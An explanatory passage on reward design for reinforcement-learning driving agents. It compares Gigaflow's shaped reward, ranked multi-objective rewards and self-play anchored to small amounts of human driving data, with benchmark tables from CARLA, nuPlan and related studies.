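Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic. It has nine terms, including the lane-centre and heading terms that designers have used for years. The bonus for moving forward is a clear example of shaping, since they report that it speeds up early training. The bonus also helps them train policies that avoid gridlock.

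Each hint is tiny on a single step, but the discount factor is 0.999, so small rewards add up over a long future. At the highest weights, a car driving straight along its preferred line collects about 0.00095 per 0.3-second step, mostly from the forward bonus. Continued forever, this is worth 0.95, slightly less than the 1 for reaching a goal. If the last goal ends the drive, circling the block forever would therefore earn almost as much as arriving, and a forward bonus a tenth larger would make circling worth more.

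Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also used the training environment to discourage agents from running red lights. They limited red lights to ten seconds because discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a long wait, which could make running the light worthwhile. Gigaflow's reward is minimal mainly in that nobody had to find the one right set of weights before training, though somebody still has to choose the terms, their ranges and the final settings.

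Learning many driving styles may also take more experience. Gigaflow trained on a trillion steps, about a thousand times as many as the largest *CaRL* run, and reached a similar nuPlan score. Its simulator is so fast that the two runs used comparable amounts of compute, but an agent that learns from camera images couldn't collect experience at that rate.

### Objectives in order of rank

Both systems still combine their terms into one number, so a large enough gain in progress can outweigh some loss of safety. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank five objectives instead of adding them together: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Safety covers collisions and leaving the road, while risk covers things like getting too close to other cars.

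For each objective, the network separately predicts a range of possible returns for every action, from bad luck to good. An action's score is the negative of the average distance between its predicted returns and the best available at each level of luck, so 0 is ideal and more negative scores are worse. The agent goes through the objectives in order, drops any action that scores clearly worse than another, and treats the rest as tied and compares them on the next objective. If several actions remain at the end, the agent picks one at random.

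"Clearly worse" means by more than a set tolerance. The scores below are made up, and the tolerance is 0.2.

| Action | Safety | Risk | Lane keeping | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Keep speed | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Accelerate | −0.60 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Safety rules out accelerating. Braking and keeping speed tie on the first three objectives, so keeping speed wins on progress. With no tolerance, braking would win on safety by 0.05 and progress would never count. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that such strict ranking can leave a car standing still for a negligible gain in clearance.

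In the CARLA simulator, agents were trained to cross junctions without traffic lights and tested at three traffic densities. The table shows the share of successful drives.

| Agent | Half density | Three-quarters | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of objectives | 73.7% | 51.3% | 43.4% |
| Separate predictions, averaged | 59.4% | 37.4% | 39.1% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 58.0% | 45.5% |
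| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 67.9% | 63.7% |

Ranking helped most in dense traffic. A weighted-sum agent with as many output branches as the ranked one reached 49.8% at full density, so extra capacity explains only part of the gain. Predicting the objectives separately did not help by itself, since averaging the predictions did worse than the ordinary sum.

With a tolerance of 0.4, most of the advantage in full traffic disappeared, so the designer still has to tune a number in place of the set of weights. The best agent still collided on 35% of drives at full density.

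A ranking can also make a bad hint harder to override than a weight does. Here lane keeping ranks above progress, so no amount of progress can justify clearly leaving the lane. A car stuck behind a parked lorry might wait forever unless the lane-keeping tolerance is wide enough to allow the detour.

### A small amount of human driving

Simple rewards don't specify much of the driving style, and agents that train only with copies of themselves can develop habits that don't suit other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained such an agent with a reward for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying off the road edge. In crowded scenes, the agent scored 59 out of 100 among cars running the same kind of policy, 45 among rule-based cars and 37 among recorded human traffic. Recorded cars cannot react, which explains some of the drop from 45 to 37 but not the drop from 59 to 45.

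Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, address this without adding reward terms. Their agent gets 1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing else. They first train a separate network, the anchor, to imitate a small sample of human driving, and then freeze it. The main policy then learns through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

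training loss = PPO loss + λ × Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) ÷ π(a))

For each action a, τ(a) is the probability that the anchor chooses it and π(a) is the probability that the agent does. The sum is averaged over the situations the agent gets into, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only choices are to brake or not, and the anchor brakes half the time. The sum is 0 if the agent also brakes half the time, and 0.83 if it brakes 5% of the time.

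The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes with recorded human traffic. A drive is clean if the agent reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road | Clean drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
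| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Using half an hour of human driving data reduced the agent's at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the agent left the road more often, so the share of clean drives hardly changed. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the rate of the agent that used half an hour of data.

The human data is a tiny part of the training, which also includes about 60 years of simulated driving and takes 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. *SPACeR* (2026) instead anchors self-play to a large imitation model. Cornelisse and colleagues note that the computation needed to run such a model limited earlier training of this kind to about a billion steps, a twentieth of theirs.

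The anchor, unlike a potential, is meant to change which policy is best, because the simple reward doesn't distinguish between polite and pushy ways of arriving. Like the χ² penalty described earlier, it also discourages good driving that people wouldn't do. Cornelisse and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for needing nine individually tuned terms. Their method replaces most of that tuning with a short recording, but the designer still has to set λ and decide whose driving to record.

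### Where shaping still helps

The results on nuPlan's Val14 benchmark don't favour the simplest reward. The table shows scores out of 100 in traffic that reacts to the car. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner.

| Planner | Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *CaRL* | Progress × penalties, plus a survival bonus | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | None | 92.1 |
| *CaRL*, tuned for nuPlan | Weighted sum that matches the benchmark | 93.1 |
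| Gigaflow | Nine terms with random weights | 93.8 |

The two highest scores both come from weighted sums. Even the simple reward needed an extra term. A car that finished its route before the 15 seconds were up could lose no more reward, so agents drove aggressively until the designers added a bonus for every step survived. That bonus can't make endless circling worthwhile, because every scene has the same fixed length.

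These small differences are weak evidence of how well the agents drive in difficult traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that following the lane and checking for collisions is almost enough to solve Val14. In the paper's own crowded scenes with rule-based traffic, the agent trained on a simple reward scored 45 and a PDM planner scored 24. A combination that hands control to the agent only when every rule-based plan fails scored 57. Gigaflow's score of 92 on the older longest6 benchmark doesn't show how well it handles difficult traffic either, because traffic in *CaRL*'s version drives two to three times as fast.

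Shaping has also done better in small-scale training. With mini-batches of 256, Roach's reward beat the simple one by 13 points, and the simple reward's results varied more between runs. Larger mini-batches seem to have closed that gap without extra driving, so a designer with one slow simulator can try them first. But *CaRL*'s reward gives credit for every metre of progress, so its results are not evidence that a truly sparse reward would work.

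The large-scale systems also had exact data on the surrounding traffic and could train for hundreds of millions of steps or more. Experience is much harder to gather for an agent that learns from cameras or in a real car, so a good shaping reward helps more there. Potential-based shaping could provide that help without changing the best policy, but neither *CaRL* nor Gigaflow tested it.
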